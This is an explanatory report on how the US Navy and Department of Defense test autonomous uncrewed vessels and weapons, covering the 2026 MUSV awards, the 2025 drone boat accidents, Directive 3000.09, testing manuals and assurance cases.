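ExecutiveGov's *Navy Awards $1.2B in MUSV Production Agreements to 3 Firms* reports that the sea trials assessed how well each vessel perceived its surroundings, navigated under the COLREGS and completed a long mission. The long mission was much shorter than 2,500 nautical miles. Chris Miller, the Navy's acting manager for robotic and autonomous systems, said vessels had to run for roughly 26 hours and more than 360 nautical miles on a single command from a control station, according to The Vanguard USA's *Navy to buy 30 medium uncrewed surface vessels for $1.2B*.

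| | Design requirement | Long run in the trials |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | 2,500 nautical miles | More than 360 nautical miles |
| Time | 100 hours | About 26 hours |
| Average speed | 25 knots | At least 14 knots |

On 29 September, the Navy announced that it would buy 30 vessels at an average of $40 million each. Galliano Marine Services, Huntington Ingalls Industries (HII) and Saronic Technologies will build ten each, with the first due before the end of September 2027. Leidos, PacMar Technologies and Sea Machines receive $15 million each and can compete for later orders.

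Reports disagree about whether the seventh company, Birdon, passed testing. Military Times' *US Navy taps 3 firms to build MUSVs for around $40M* (2026) lists it among the companies that completed testing, while The Vanguard USA, citing USNI News, reports that it did not meet the requirements. The second account is more likely, because Birdon is missing from the completion awards listed in The Maritime Executive's *U.S. Navy Takes First Big Unmanned Step, Buying 30 Production MUSV Hulls*.

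If so, six of the seven vessels passed, and the Navy needed other grounds for choosing among them. Defense Daily's *Navy Awards Contracts To Three MUSV Phase One Trials Winners* calls the three winners the highest performing, but the Navy also weighed design, production schedule and cost. The contracts therefore do not show which vessel makes the best decisions. A vessel with better collision avoidance could have lost because it was expensive or slow to build.

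### What a pass says about endurance

A 26-hour run with one command is evidence that a vessel's engines, steering and software can work together overnight without help. It is much weaker evidence that the vessel could complete the 100-hour voyage in the requirements. If a vessel needs help once every 26 hours on average, and is equally likely to need it at any time, it has a 37 per cent chance of completing a 26-hour run without help, but only a 2 per cent chance of completing 100 hours.

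Leidos said that Sea Hunter, an uncrewed ship that ONR's chief counts among the office's successes, operated autonomously for more than 2,000 nautical miles during the 2026 RIMPAC naval exercise, according to Defense Daily's *Leidos MUSVs Successfully Operated With Navy At RIMPAC, Carrier Strike Group*. That is more than five times the distance of the trial run, but Leidos still did not win a production contract in September.

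The requirements for passing will also change in the next round. Miller has dropped those for high speed and refuelling at sea so that more companies can compete. Testing could begin as early as 16 November, and the Navy will assess proposals over five years. Buyers who compare vessels from the two rounds will need to check which requirements each one met.

### What a pass leaves open about traffic and combat

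The most detailed public result comes from Saronic, one of the winners. *Saronic Wins Navy Production Contract for 180-Foot Autonomous Surface Vessel* (Schuler, 2026) reports the company's claim that its 180-foot vessel, Marauder, completed more than 140 scenarios without failure in eight days of continuous operation. In some scenarios Marauder manoeuvred around other vessels, and in others it had to detect, track and follow traffic without radar. Saronic used the same vessel throughout and ran the scenarios back to back. This makes the result more convincing, because preparing a fresh boat for each test can hide wear and gradual faults.

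People designed the 140 scenarios, so they are not a random sample of the encounters that Marauder will meet in service, and the results do not set an upper bound on its failure rate there. The same results from a random sample would rule out only failure rates above about 1 in 47. A vessel that failed that often and met ten others a day would have a failure roughly every five days.

The result also depends on what counted as a failure. A vessel that crosses ahead of a cargo ship and misses it by a mile avoids a collision but would lose most of its marks under the MIT scoring method. If the Navy published the type of each encounter, the distance at which the vessel first acted and the closest approach, outsiders could score all seven vessels the same way. The Navy could still withhold the scenarios it wants to reuse.

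Combat makes the same decisions harder because a vessel that transmits radar or radio signals reveals its position to an enemy. The Navy therefore asked for vessels that can operate silently. A silent vessel must rely on cameras and other passive sensors, and cannot radio its operator for help. The trials tested parts of this problem in the scenarios without radar and the long run on one command. A more demanding test would combine radio silence with rough seas, darkness and heavy traffic, since a vessel that handles each condition separately may still fail when they occur together.

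None of the three abilities the Navy named involves an opponent, so passing a test of them is little evidence of how a vessel would cope with an opposing crew trying to lure it onto a sandbank or block its cameras.

In July 2026, US forces used three Corsairs, Saronic's smaller, 24-foot boats, in strikes on Iranian naval infrastructure at Bandar Abbas. US Central Command described this as the first combat use of American sea drones, according to Schuler. A month earlier, a Corsair had picked up two Army aviators after their helicopter crashed off Oman. These operations show that the boats can be useful in war, but not how often they fail. Attacking a port, whose position is known, also probably requires less judgement than deciding whether an approaching boat is hostile.

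Richards argues that the Navy should use its prototypes to learn more than whether they meet a requirement. A long voyage demonstrates engineering ability. Sailors who repeatedly operate a vessel alongside destroyers and supply ships can also learn how to use it when communications degrade, and whether the Navy asked for the right vessel, which is the question validation is meant to answer. Miller's changes for the next round alter the requirements, but the reason he gave was competition between companies, not what sailors had learned at sea.

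### Demonstrations and tests

A test needs a failure criterion set beforehand. A demonstration shows that a system can do something at least once, and its organisers can decide afterwards what counts as success. An event's official name does not reliably show which of the two it is. The Navy called the MUSV trials "at-sea demonstrations", but they had requirements that a vessel could fail to meet.

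The Navy also uses the word "demonstration" for a set of engine trials with an unusually clear criterion. Congress required them before a planned Large Unmanned Surface Vessel could enter formal development. NAVSEA, the command that oversees Navy ship engineering, reports that four engine plants each ran for 720 continuous hours (30 days). The trials allowed no human intervention or maintenance, so even replacing a filter would have counted as a failure.

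A test can have a clear criterion and still be undemanding. If breakdowns are equally likely at any time, one run without a breakdown rules out, with 95 per cent confidence, only engine plants that break down more often than about once every ten days. The four runs cannot simply be added together to support a stronger claim, because the engine plants were different.

A 2026 voyage by the T38 Devil Ray, a 38-foot boat, is closer to a pure demonstration. The boat operated without an escort for eight days off California, up to about 400 nautical miles from the coast. A Navy official quoted in GovCIO Media's *Navy Mission Shows Promise of Autonomous Boats for Pacific Ops* said the voyage moved the assessment of autonomy "closer to the operating conditions that matter". This seems fair because, unlike this voyage, many trials of uncrewed boats have a crewed boat nearby that can step in.

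According to MarineLink's *MARTAC T38 USV Completes 8-Day Autonomous Mission Offshore*, the manufacturer, MARTAC, said that the boat had safely avoided several stationary and moving objects, and that this further demonstrated compliance with the COLREGS. But a boat can avoid a collision while breaking the rules, and other vessels' crews may have kept clear of this one. The boat averaged just over 4 knots, so it covered roughly 770 nautical miles in eight days. The range MARTAC gives for the boat on full tanks, more than 2,400 nautical miles, is therefore an extrapolation.

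For two of the eight days, the T38 was deliberately run on one engine at a time while holding its position. MARTAC reported no loss of performance. This could have been a useful test of how the boat copes with a lost engine if the organisers had announced beforehand how much drift would count as failure.

The Navy's aircraft demonstration in September 2026 was more limited. At the Gray Flag exercise in California, personnel wrote a mission plan specifying what an uncrewed MQ-20 Avenger should do and when, then sent it to the aircraft, which carried it out. Ceder (2026), in *Navy successfully tests new autonomous aircraft feature aimed at simplifying mission planning*, calls the test successful. It established that the planning software and the aircraft could exchange a plan. This matters to operators, who would otherwise need separate planning tools for crewed and uncrewed aircraft. But following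 a timed list of instructions is closer to automation than to autonomy, and the flight provides little evidence about how the aircraft would respond if the plan no longer suited the situation.

A test of the same feature could have started with a criterion such as "the aircraft must reject any plan that sends it through closed airspace". Testers could then have sent it 50 plans, ten of them with a deliberate error, and counted how many of the ten it accepted.

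### The 2025 drone boat accidents

In April 2025, the Navy office that buys uncrewed vessels called a successful demonstration of the software that controlled BlackSea Technologies' boats "a major step forward". Within a few months, BlackSea boats were involved in two accidents, according to a Reuters report that TRT World carried.

In the first accident, a support boat was towing a BlackSea boat when the BlackSea boat suddenly accelerated. The support boat capsized and threw its captain into the water. Rescuers recovered the captain, who declined medical attention.

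The second accident happened a few weeks later, in July, during a Navy test off California. One drone boat stalled, and while officials were trying to fix a software fault, another hit its starboard side, jumped over its deck and landed back in the water. Saronic had built one of the boats and BlackSea the other.

A single anonymous source with direct knowledge told Reuters that both accidents resulted from a combination of software failures and human error. The source said the failures included breakdowns in communication between the boats' onboard systems and external autonomy software (software from another supplier that tells the boat where to go). The Navy and both boat builders declined to comment.

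The Defense Innovation Unit, which had bought technology for the tests, then paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, which supplied autonomy software for some of the vessels. Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters about the pause. L3Harris said it stood behind the safety of its product. The pause does not establish that the company's software caused either accident.

### Which earlier tests might have caught the faults

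The reported causes are too general to show which test would have prevented the accidents, but tests that corrupt the messages between programs, as Carnegie Mellon's ASTAA does, seem best suited to a communication failure. Engineers could cut, delay or repeat the messages between the autonomy software and the boat's own controller, and check that the engine goes to idle every time.

For example, the autonomy software might order 20 knots just before the link drops. If the link comes back after a crew has taken the boat in tow, the controller could carry out the old order. Reuters did not report this exact sequence, but it shows how two programs that each work correctly can be dangerous together. The maker of the controller may assume that every order is recent, while the maker of the autonomy software assumes that the controller discards old ones. A bench test could find this fault in minutes,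 without a boat in the water.

Scenario tests might have helped with the collision. A stopped vessel in the boat's path is an obvious case to include, and the COLREGS require power-driven vessels to keep clear of one that cannot manoeuvre because of a breakdown. However, a simulator that tests only the decision software might not model failures in the link that carries orders to the engine and rudder. The boat would then pass in the simulator but still hit the stopped vessel if the link failed at sea. Testers would need to combine a stalled vessel and a broken link in one scenario, which a covering array with both as factors would do automatically.

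The towing accident would be harder to catch with a benchmark, because testers choose scenarios from a boat's missions, such as patrolling or following another vessel, and these don't include being towed home. A formal proof could have shown that the engine stays off during a tow, but only if someone had specified that requirement. A simple switch that disconnects the engine might have prevented the accident regardless of what the software did.

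Software tests would not have caught the human errors either. To catch them, the Navy would need to rehearse the trial with the people who run it, including the handover of control from the software to a crew. A rehearsal might show that the towing crew believe the boat is switched off while an operator on shore can still command it.

### Hazard analysis before a trial

Engineers can use hazard analysis to find such problems before testing. In one common method, they list every command in the system, including those that people give, and ask what would happen if each were missing, came at the wrong moment, or lasted too long. Asking what would happen if a towed boat received a throttle command at the wrong moment points directly to the accident in which the support boat capsized. The engineers then look for what could cause the hazardous command, such as an old message or an operator's mistake,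 and add a safeguard against each cause.

Some of these safeguards are rules for the people who run the trial, such as who may take control, when to abandon a run and how far away other boats must stay. A test team can set these rules without knowing why the software makes each decision. The analysis is still limited to what its participants can imagine, but it lets them consider what a boat's throttle might do under tow before a boat capsizes.

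## What defence rules and standards require

Whether a test team must do a hazard analysis depends on which document covers its vehicle. Department of Defense directives, instructions and manuals bind the Department's own staff, who can pass the requirements on to companies through contracts. Guidebooks recommend methods. Standards from engineering societies are voluntary unless a contract or regulation cites them.

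The main rule for weapons is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), and the main rule for operational testing is its Manual 5000.101, *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024). Neither sets a maximum failure rate for all systems.

| Document | Force | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | Binding | Weapons with autonomous or semi-autonomous functions |
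| Manual 5000.101 | Binding | Operational and live-fire testing of autonomous systems and systems that use AI |
| Instruction 5000.61 | Binding | Simulations that support defence decisions |
| 2025 guidebook on developmental testing | Guidance | Military machines that act by themselves in the physical world |
| IEEE P2817 | Voluntary, not yet published | Verification of autonomous systems |

### Which weapons need senior approval

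Under the directive, an autonomous weapon system can, once activated, select and engage targets without further action by an operator, even if an operator is watching and can override it. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets an operator has selected. The operator may select a specific group, such as a particular flotilla, but not a whole class. If a sailor told the patrol boat to attack any boat of a certain model, the patrol boat would be selecting the targets.

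The directive does not apply to unarmed vehicles, and it exempts several kinds of weapon from senior approval.

| Version of the patrol boat | Senior approval |
|---|---|
| Unarmed, and only intercepts and identifies other craft | Outside the directive |
| Armed, with a sailor selecting each target | Not required |
| Armed, and selects uncrewed attack boats rushing at a crewed warship while a sailor supervises | Not required |
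| Armed, and selects crewed boats to fire on | Required twice |

The Under Secretaries for policy and for research and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff give the first approval before formal development. They check the design and the plans, including whether the design accounts for risks to bystanders and the planned testing is adequate. The second approval comes before fielding, when the Under Secretary for acquisition replaces the one for research. For this approval, the officials need to see test results, trained operators and a system for monitoring the weapon in service.

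A weapon that is exempt from these reviews must still go through the directive's testing, and the same seems to be true of one that gets a waiver. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior reviews in cases of urgent military need, but the waiver clause does not mention the separate section on testing. In wartime, it may be hard to waive the reviews without also skipping the tests. The Defense Science Board found in 2012 that autonomous technology had bypassed formal testing because of urgent needs.

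A modified weapon needs both approvals again if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ so much that the earlier approval no longer covers it. If the officials approved the armed patrol boat for daylight use in one harbour, a commander who wanted to use it at night in another would have to ask whether the change was substantial, and the directive gives no measure for deciding that.

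Outsiders cannot see how strict the reviews are. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that Pentagon officials repeatedly declined to say which weapons had been or would be reviewed. Legislators have drafted a provision that would require the Secretary of Defense to notify Congress within 30 days of any waiver and give the reason for it, according to a summary by the Emerging Technology Observatory.

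### What the directive requires of testing

Every weapon covered by the directive must undergo rigorous hardware and software verification and validation, then realistic developmental and operational testing. The tests must give enough confidence that the weapon will work against "adaptive adversaries" who use realistic countermeasures. Passing trials without an opponent, like those the Navy described for its MUSVs in 2026, would not be enough for an armed vessel that fell under the directive.

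Testing must also include "analysis of unanticipated emergent behavior". Testers cannot write a test for a behaviour they have not anticipated, so they have to create conditions in which it might appear and look for it. For the patrol boat, they could run several boats together for long periods and study any unexpected behaviour, such as two boats yielding to each other in the harbour mouth. The directive does not say how many boats or hours would be enough.

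Changes to a system after its first operational tests require more testing to make sure that they have not weakened critical safety features. The rules refer to "operating states", which for the patrol boat might be patrol, intercept and return. Suppose engineers respond to the 2025 towing accident by adding an "under tow" state in which the engine stays off. The Director, Operational Test and Evaluation can order tests of the new state. If the change also affects how the boat moves between its existing states, the Director can order new operational tests of the whole boat. Those tests might reveal that the boat can go straight from "under tow" to "intercept".

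A list of states is less helpful for deciding what to test in a neural network, because retraining can change how a boat responds to every vessel it sees without adding any state that an engineer would list. The directive still requires testing after retraining, because it covers any change.

Testers must also confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram the weapon's algorithms with new data. Speed matters in war because an enemy who learns to hide behind tugs will keep doing so until the software improves. But each update weakens the evidence from earlier tests, and an urgent update cannot wait for another two months of clean trials. The directive requires automated tools, such as simulation, whenever feasible, so the evidence for an updated weapon may depend heavily on how good the simulator is.

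The directive refers to "sufficient confidence" and "acceptable levels" of risk without giving numbers. A single number for all weapons would make little sense, since jamming the wrong radio does less harm than firing on the wrong boat. The directive therefore ties the standard of testing to the possible consequences of an unintended attack. It also requires the Under Secretary for research to oversee work on minimum thresholds of risk and reliability, but no such thresholds appear to be public. Two review panels could therefore reach different decisions from the same 1,000 trials without failures, and both would be following the rules.

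### The order to rewrite the directive

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, gave Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive, and requires a review every year. In March, the Congressional Research Service (2026) listed January 2023 as the date of the latest update. No newer version appears to be public as of early December, so the 2023 text is probably still in force.

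A week after the order, Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to Hegseth to ask how the Pentagon would limit the risks if the new version sped up fielding or compressed testing. Gallego (2026) was worried about friendly fire and harm to civilians. He also thought an enemy might trick a hastily fielded weapon into causing an accident in an allied country, so that the ally would restrict US access to its bases. The possibility of such tricks is another reason to test against a clever opponent.

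Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official whose job in 2022 was to update the directive, is less concerned. He trusts the military to put reliability first in the weapons it deploys, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. Troops have a strong interest in weapons that work, but this protects them better against frequent failures than against rare ones, which they might not discover until a weapon had been in service for months.

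The directive's 2023 text calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and allows a weapon to choose its own targets after activation. This is a looser requirement than a defence official described to NOTUS, saying that under the directive a human operator has always been "in the loop" when using autonomous capabilities. A commander might exercise the required judgement hours before the weapon chooses a target, when deciding where to send the boat and for how long, and would then depend on test results to predict what the boat will do.

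The Senate's defence bill would put parts of the directive's testing requirements into law and require the Pentagon to report incidents involving autonomous weapons. The House version would require the Pentagon to update the directive but leave it more discretion, and it is uncertain whether the Senate's rules will become law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. Incident reports would also help testers, because engineers need to know what caused accidents at other companies to design tests for those causes. Reuters had to rely on an anonymous source for the causes of the 2025 drone boat accidents.

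The directive's scope is also disputed. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike should count as a weapon system in its own right. Under the current text, a boat whose operator approves each target is semi-autonomous even if software proposes every target. If the operator almost always accepts the proposals, the software's errors matter nearly as much as they would in an autonomous weapon, but the directive does not require a senior official's review.

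### What operational testers must evaluate

Manual 5000.101 also covers unarmed systems, so it would apply to the patrol boat even without a gun. Operational testers must judge whether a system is effective, suitable for its users and able to survive attack. For systems that use AI, the manual adds several subjects that a count of successful missions would not cover.

The manual requires testers to evaluate whether users can predict what the system will do, including when it leaves the conditions it was designed for. Testers could pause a replay of an encounter, ask the sailors what the boat will do next and compare their answers with what it did. Testers must also evaluate whether users notice unexpected behaviour in time to prevent harm. They might make the boat drift slowly off its patrol route and time how long the operator takes to intervene. The directive assumes that operators can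 stop a weapon that malfunctions, and a test like this would show whether they can.

Live-fire testing traditionally means shooting at a vehicle to see how well it survives. For AI, the manual extends it to deliberate attacks that poison the training data, use inputs designed to mislead the model, or try to extract information from it. An enemy who trained the patrol boat's camera network to ignore boats with a certain hull pattern could defeat the patrol boat without shooting at it.

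Testers must also define the range of conditions in which the system will operate and explain why their evidence supports its performance across all of them. The manual lists combinatorial testing, which includes covering arrays, as one of the techniques to use. Its glossary describes the aim as testing all possible interactions of the inputs. A practical array covers only combinations of a few inputs at a time, so a test plan that cites the method should state how many.

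All of this requires information from the developer, so test organisations are supposed to help write contracts that give them access to training data, trained models and training settings. A company that regards these as trade secrets may resist, and the Navy will have more bargaining power before it signs the contract than after.

### What the manual leaves out

The manual focuses on supervised learning, in which a network learns from labelled examples, because test procedures for it are the most mature. It does not apply to reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error), generative AI or "other advanced types of AI". The Pentagon intends to extend the manual to these when their test procedures mature.

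This exclusion affects the parts of a boat that are hardest to test. A network that recognises ferries in photographs probably learned from labelled examples, so the manual covers it. The manual does not cover a planner that learned pursuit tactics by trial and error, as DARPA intended for the ship in its Assured Autonomy programme, or a language model that turns a commander's written order into a patrol plan. One boat could contain all three, and its testers would have detailed procedures only for the network that recognises ferries.

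The excluded software is still subject to other rules. If the boat is an armed system under Directive 3000.09, the directive's testing requirements apply regardless of how the software learned. The Pentagon's general instructions on testing also cover the boat as a whole. But testers lack binding guidance on how to evaluate these kinds of AI, such as how to build an independent dataset for a planner whose own actions determine what it sees next.

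Two efforts could fill the gap. The White House memorandum gave defence and intelligence officials 120 days, until 3 October 2026, to submit standard methods for testing, evaluating, verifying and validating AI. The methods were to be reviewed before any publication, and some may be classified. The other effort is the Defense Innovation Unit's evaluation harness, which should work with any kind of AI. Neither appears to have produced a public replacement for the missing procedures, and the manual's exclusion still seems to stand.

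### The 2025 guidebook

The Department of Defense's September 2025 guidebook on developmental testing gives non-binding advice on some of the same subjects. It applies to learned and hand-written AI in machines that act physically, at any stage from early simulation to service. It recommends applying the principles of Directive 3000.09 to unarmed systems, which the directive does not require.

A table in the guidebook matches 15 challenges with 29 methods. The challenges range from vague requirements and missing data to software whose workings nobody can inspect. The table links formal verification, for example, to requirements, exploitable vulnerabilities, safety and test coverage. It links simulation to only two challenges, test coverage and testing the cycle in which a machine observes, decides and acts. A test team can use the table to find methods to consider, but it does not show how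 well a method works or how much of it is enough.

The guidebook also describes how to combine methods. Testers start with large batches of cheap tests on one component, such as the patrol boat's vessel detector. They set aside conditions in which the component nearly always succeeds or nearly always fails, because more tests there would teach them little. They then run a few expensive, realistic tests in the remaining conditions. If the results disagree with those from the cheap tests, the testers correct the simulation and run the batch again. Once the results agree, they add another component or a wider range of conditions and repeat the cycle.

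This is an efficient way to find where a system's performance breaks down. To estimate a failure rate, testers would still have to weight the results, as with the tests in fog.

The guidebook does not claim that its list of methods is complete or that the methods guarantee success. It does not appear to set a general pass mark either. That is reasonable for a catalogue that covers everything from small drones to ships, but a programme manager could apply all 29 methods to a boat and still not know whether it was good enough.

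Advice also has limited effect if few people are available to explain it. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, reported on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. It surveyed one official from each project about the principles for responsible AI in a 2021 Pentagon memo. Four said their project's requirements did not align with the principles, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026).

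Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, pointed out that the principles are in a memo, not a department instruction. The Pentagon's responsible AI division had authority to hire ten people in 2023 but had filled only three posts by February 2026. Ten projects are too few to estimate how common the problem is, and KJZZ reports that some were at an early stage. The answers about monitoring are still a concern because monitoring is mandatory for any of them that fall under Directive 3000.09.

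### Accrediting a simulator

Anyone who uses a simulation to support a defence decision must follow Instruction 5000.61. According to the Department of Defense's 2025 guidebook, the simulation must undergo verification and validation throughout its life, and an official must accredit it for a specific intended use, which requires more than a general statement that it is realistic.

The Keyport trial shows why the specific use matters. An official might reasonably accredit that simulator for finding scenarios worth trying in the water, but its tidal data were too poor to predict when the vehicle would reach a waypoint or how much charge it would have left.

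Accreditation is harder for a simulator that generates camera images, because an image can look realistic to a person but differ from a photograph in ways that affect a neural network. The patrol boat's testers could photograph 500 real encounters, recreate them in the simulator and compare the network's errors on the two sets. If the network missed kayaks in 2 per cent of the simulated images and 9 per cent of the photographs, the testers should not use the simulator to estimate how often the boat misses kayaks. They might still be able to use it to test how the boat manoeuvres around a kayak it has detected.

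Manual 5000.101 also requires testers to track the hardware and software versions in their simulated test environments. If an engineer changes how the simulator draws waves, the 500-image comparison is out of date, and testers cannot tell which earlier results to trust unless they know which version produced each one.

### Navy and industry standards

Directive 3000.09 cites MIL-STD-882E, the Pentagon's standard for system safety. Engineers use it to list hazards and rate each one by how severe and how likely an accident would be. For software, they rate how much control it has instead of estimating a failure rate. Software that controls dangerous hardware with no chance for anyone to intervene goes in the highest control category. If its failure could also be catastrophic, engineers must analyse its requirements, architecture, design and code, and test its safety in depth.

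This approach suits conventional software better than neural networks, because reading a network's code reveals little about its behaviour. The civil aviation standard DO-178C, which some military aircraft programmes also use, has a similar problem. It requires tests of the most critical software to exercise every decision in the code. A neural network may repeat the same few lines of arithmetic for every image, so a handful of images could exercise all of them while revealing almost nothing about which boats the network will miss. ASTM International's aircraft standard F3269 instead uses runtime assurance to contain software that engineers cannot fully verify.

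The Navy's Unmanned Maritime Autonomy Architecture standardises the messages that parts of an uncrewed vessel's software exchange, so the Navy can replace one company's autonomy software without rewriting the rest. A shared format could also prevent some of the communication errors between programs that may have contributed to the 2025 accidents. But a controller could read every message correctly and still act on an order that was ten minutes old. Conforming to the architecture shows only that the parts can communicate, so testers would have to check separately that the vessel behaves safely.

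IEEE P2817, the forthcoming guide from Redfield's working group, deals more directly with behaviour. The IEEE uses "guide" for documents that describe good approaches without making any of them mandatory. P2817 could therefore give the Navy and its suppliers a common vocabulary and a set of methods to choose from, but it would not set requirements that a company could fail to meet.

### Changes to the testing offices

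Under the rules, the office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation approves operational test plans for major programmes, decides what data to collect after fielding and can order new tests when a weapon changes. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior leader, about half its previous staff. He argued that the office was slowing the delivery of weapons by doing redundant work that the law did not require. Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee, objected that such a small staff might not be able to oversee critical programmes.

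Both arguments could be partly right. Some of the office's work may have duplicated tests by the armed services, which have their own operational test agencies. But autonomous systems need more attention after fielding than conventional ones, because their software changes more often and each change may require new tests. A smaller office will have to choose which changes to examine, and it may not know which ones matter until someone tests them.

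On 30 September 2026, Hegseth started Project Agincourt, which is meant to lead to a new Autonomous Warfare Command by October 2027. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* recommends watching an uncrewed systems office for developmental testing and a joint task force for operational testing. A Senate bill would also create a command for robotic and autonomous systems with its own authority to run operational tests.

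Putting testers close to the troops who will use a system could make the tests more realistic. It could also create a conflict of interest, because a command whose purpose is to field autonomous systems quickly would be judging whether those systems were ready. The armed services already face a milder version of this conflict, and independent oversight of their test plans is one of the safeguards against it.

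The project's leaders, Owen West and Max Strasiser, wrote in October that "competitions, exercises and combat performance" would determine which systems the Pentagon buys in quantity, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*. Combat comes too late to provide the evidence that Directive 3000.09 requires, because the directive counts any operational use as fielding, even if the weapon is a prototype. A weapon that needs senior approval must therefore complete its testing and second review before it is first used in combat, unless the review is waived.

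## How test results are combined into a decision to field a system

Officials deciding whether to field an autonomous patrol boat might receive a proof about its steering software, a list of failures from a simulator, scores from staged encounters and logs from a few weeks at sea. These results cover different parts of the boat, and no formula combines them into a single number. The Department of Defense acknowledges in its 2025 guidebook that no single method can supply enough evidence. Testers therefore have to plan tests whose results complement each other, then write an argument that connects them.

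### Cheap tests, expensive tests and disagreements

In the guidebook's test cycle, testers use many cheap tests to choose a few realistic ones. Suppose that in 100,000 simulated encounters, the boat nearly always succeeds in open water with one other vessel and nearly always fails in a narrow channel with five. The testers therefore use their 20 sea trials to test a case in between, two vessels crossing in a moderate current, which has a simulated failure rate of 2 per cent.

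A few trials can refute a simulation much more easily than they can confirm it. If the boat fails four of the 20 trials, the simulator is almost certainly wrong, because a boat with a true failure rate of 2 per cent would fail four or more only about 6 times in 10,000. If the boat passes all 20, the testers learn much less, because a boat with a true failure rate of 10 per cent would still do this 12 per cent of the time.

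A disagreement between the simulator and a sea trial also casts doubt on the tests that nobody ran at sea, because testers relied on the simulator to decide which conditions were easy enough to skip. If it underestimates the effect of current on a crossing, it may do the same in those conditions. Engineers therefore rerun the whole batch of simulations after repairing the simulator. Testers could also reserve a few sea trials for conditions that look easy, since they would otherwise never discover that the simulator had underestimated the difficulty there.

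According to the guidebook, when cheaper tests disagree with sea trials, the cheaper tests usually rest on a flawed model or assumption. Engineers should first check that the trial used the right software and that the hired boats followed their planned courses, or they may adjust a good simulator to match a faulty trial. Once they have used sea trial results to correct the model, they need new trials to check it.

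Sometimes a simulation's flaw is in its scoring rather than its physics. DARPA's dogfighting software easily beat a human pilot in simulation. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Military AI Will Mean Overhauling Test as Well as Tactics*, Josh Wallin of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, recounts that safety pilots kept switching the software off in a real aircraft because of the same novel manoeuvres that had excited its developers. Shield AI (2025), a developer of autonomous aircraft software, reports that pilots found the AI too aggressive when closing in for a gunshot, and that its precision and safety improved in later flights after engineers added a limit on closing speed to its training.

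Some test methods fall between fast simulation and trials at sea. For example, testers can run the software on the boat's own computer to see whether it makes decisions in time. A planner that takes a fifth of a second on a laboratory machine might take three seconds on the boat. At 20 knots, the boat would travel 31 metres in those three seconds. Testers can also send the real boat after simulated intruders.

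### An assurance case for keeping clear of traffic

An assurance case sets out the argument that links test results to a claim. *What Counts as Progress in the T&E of Autonomy?* (Tate, 2019) works backwards from the case to the arguments it needs, then to the evidence, measurements and instruments. Testers who write the case only after the trials may find that nobody recorded a measurement it needs, such as when the boat under test first detected each vessel.

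Suppose the claim is that, in daylight and coastal waters, the patrol boat stays at least 200 metres from every other vessel unless ordered closer. The table shows a short case with invented results.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| The boat detects every vessel in time | Sea trials: 60 encounters without a miss, eight of them with kayaks | Detection of small craft |
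| Given accurate positions, its planner never orders a course that leads inside 200 metres | Formal proof | The proof assumes that other vessels stay below 15 knots and turn slowly |
| The boat also avoids vessels that break those assumptions | Simulation search: every failure found involved a craft faster than 25 knots | Failures that the search missed |
| Its manoeuvres are early and clear enough for other crews to understand | 500 simulated encounters, all above the pass mark on the MIT scoring method | Whether real crews would react as the simulator assumes |
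| Its engine and rudder carry out the planner's orders | The same 60 encounters at sea | Rare mechanical and communication faults |

Strong evidence for one sub-claim cannot make up for weak evidence for another, because the boat could come within 200 metres of another vessel if any one of them is false. The evidence is weakest for detection, because the proof, the search and the scored encounters all give the planner the other vessel's position. None of them tests what happens when the boat fails to detect a vessel.

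If the sea trials are a random sample of encounters, 60 without a miss rule out overall miss rates above about 5 per cent. The eight kayak encounters rule out only miss rates above 31 per cent for kayaks, and another million simulations of the planner would not lower that limit. To lower it to 1 per cent, testers would need 299 kayak encounters without a miss. They could hire kayakers and run 20 encounters a day for 15 days, preferably in different light and sea conditions. They could also limit the claim to waters where kayaks do not go.

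The guidebook tells people writing a case to list its "defeaters", which are reasons the claim might be false despite the evidence. One would be that engineers retrained the camera network after the sea trials. Another would be that a mission might overrun and leave the boat at sea after dark. To answer the second, the case needs another sub-claim that the boat will return or hand over control before dusk.

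Kapusta, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems*, propose using assurance cases for AI throughout the Defense Department. They work for the Pentagon's AI office, the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory and MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centres for the government. Every system would have the same top-level claim: within its defined scope, it achieves its intended outcomes without unacceptable risks, throughout its life. The process has three phases:

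1. Prepare. Developers define the system's scope, including foreseeable misuse, and agree on the sub-claims, the evidence needed and who will review it.
2. Establish. Testers assess the system and engineers improve it, repeatedly, until the reviewers accept the case.
3. Maintain. Operators monitor the system, and testers reassess it at regular intervals, after major changes and when new risks appear.

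Kapusta and colleagues want a single case to make approval faster and more rigorous. Separate offices now review safety, cybersecurity, and legal and ethical questions, so developers may have to repeat tests for each one. Separate reviews can also miss faults that involve more than one office's area. A cybersecurity team might check the patrol boat's network for intruders while a safety team checks its steering, and neither might test whether a pattern painted on a hull can make the boat turn the wrong way. A single case would let the offices reuse each other's results and notice what nobody had tested.

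This is plausible, but Kapusta and colleagues report no measurements of time saved, and they acknowledge that programmes need more detailed instructions to apply the framework. The framework would also require the safety boards to work differently. The Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA) found that the boards act mainly as certifying bodies, with little connection to development or other testing.

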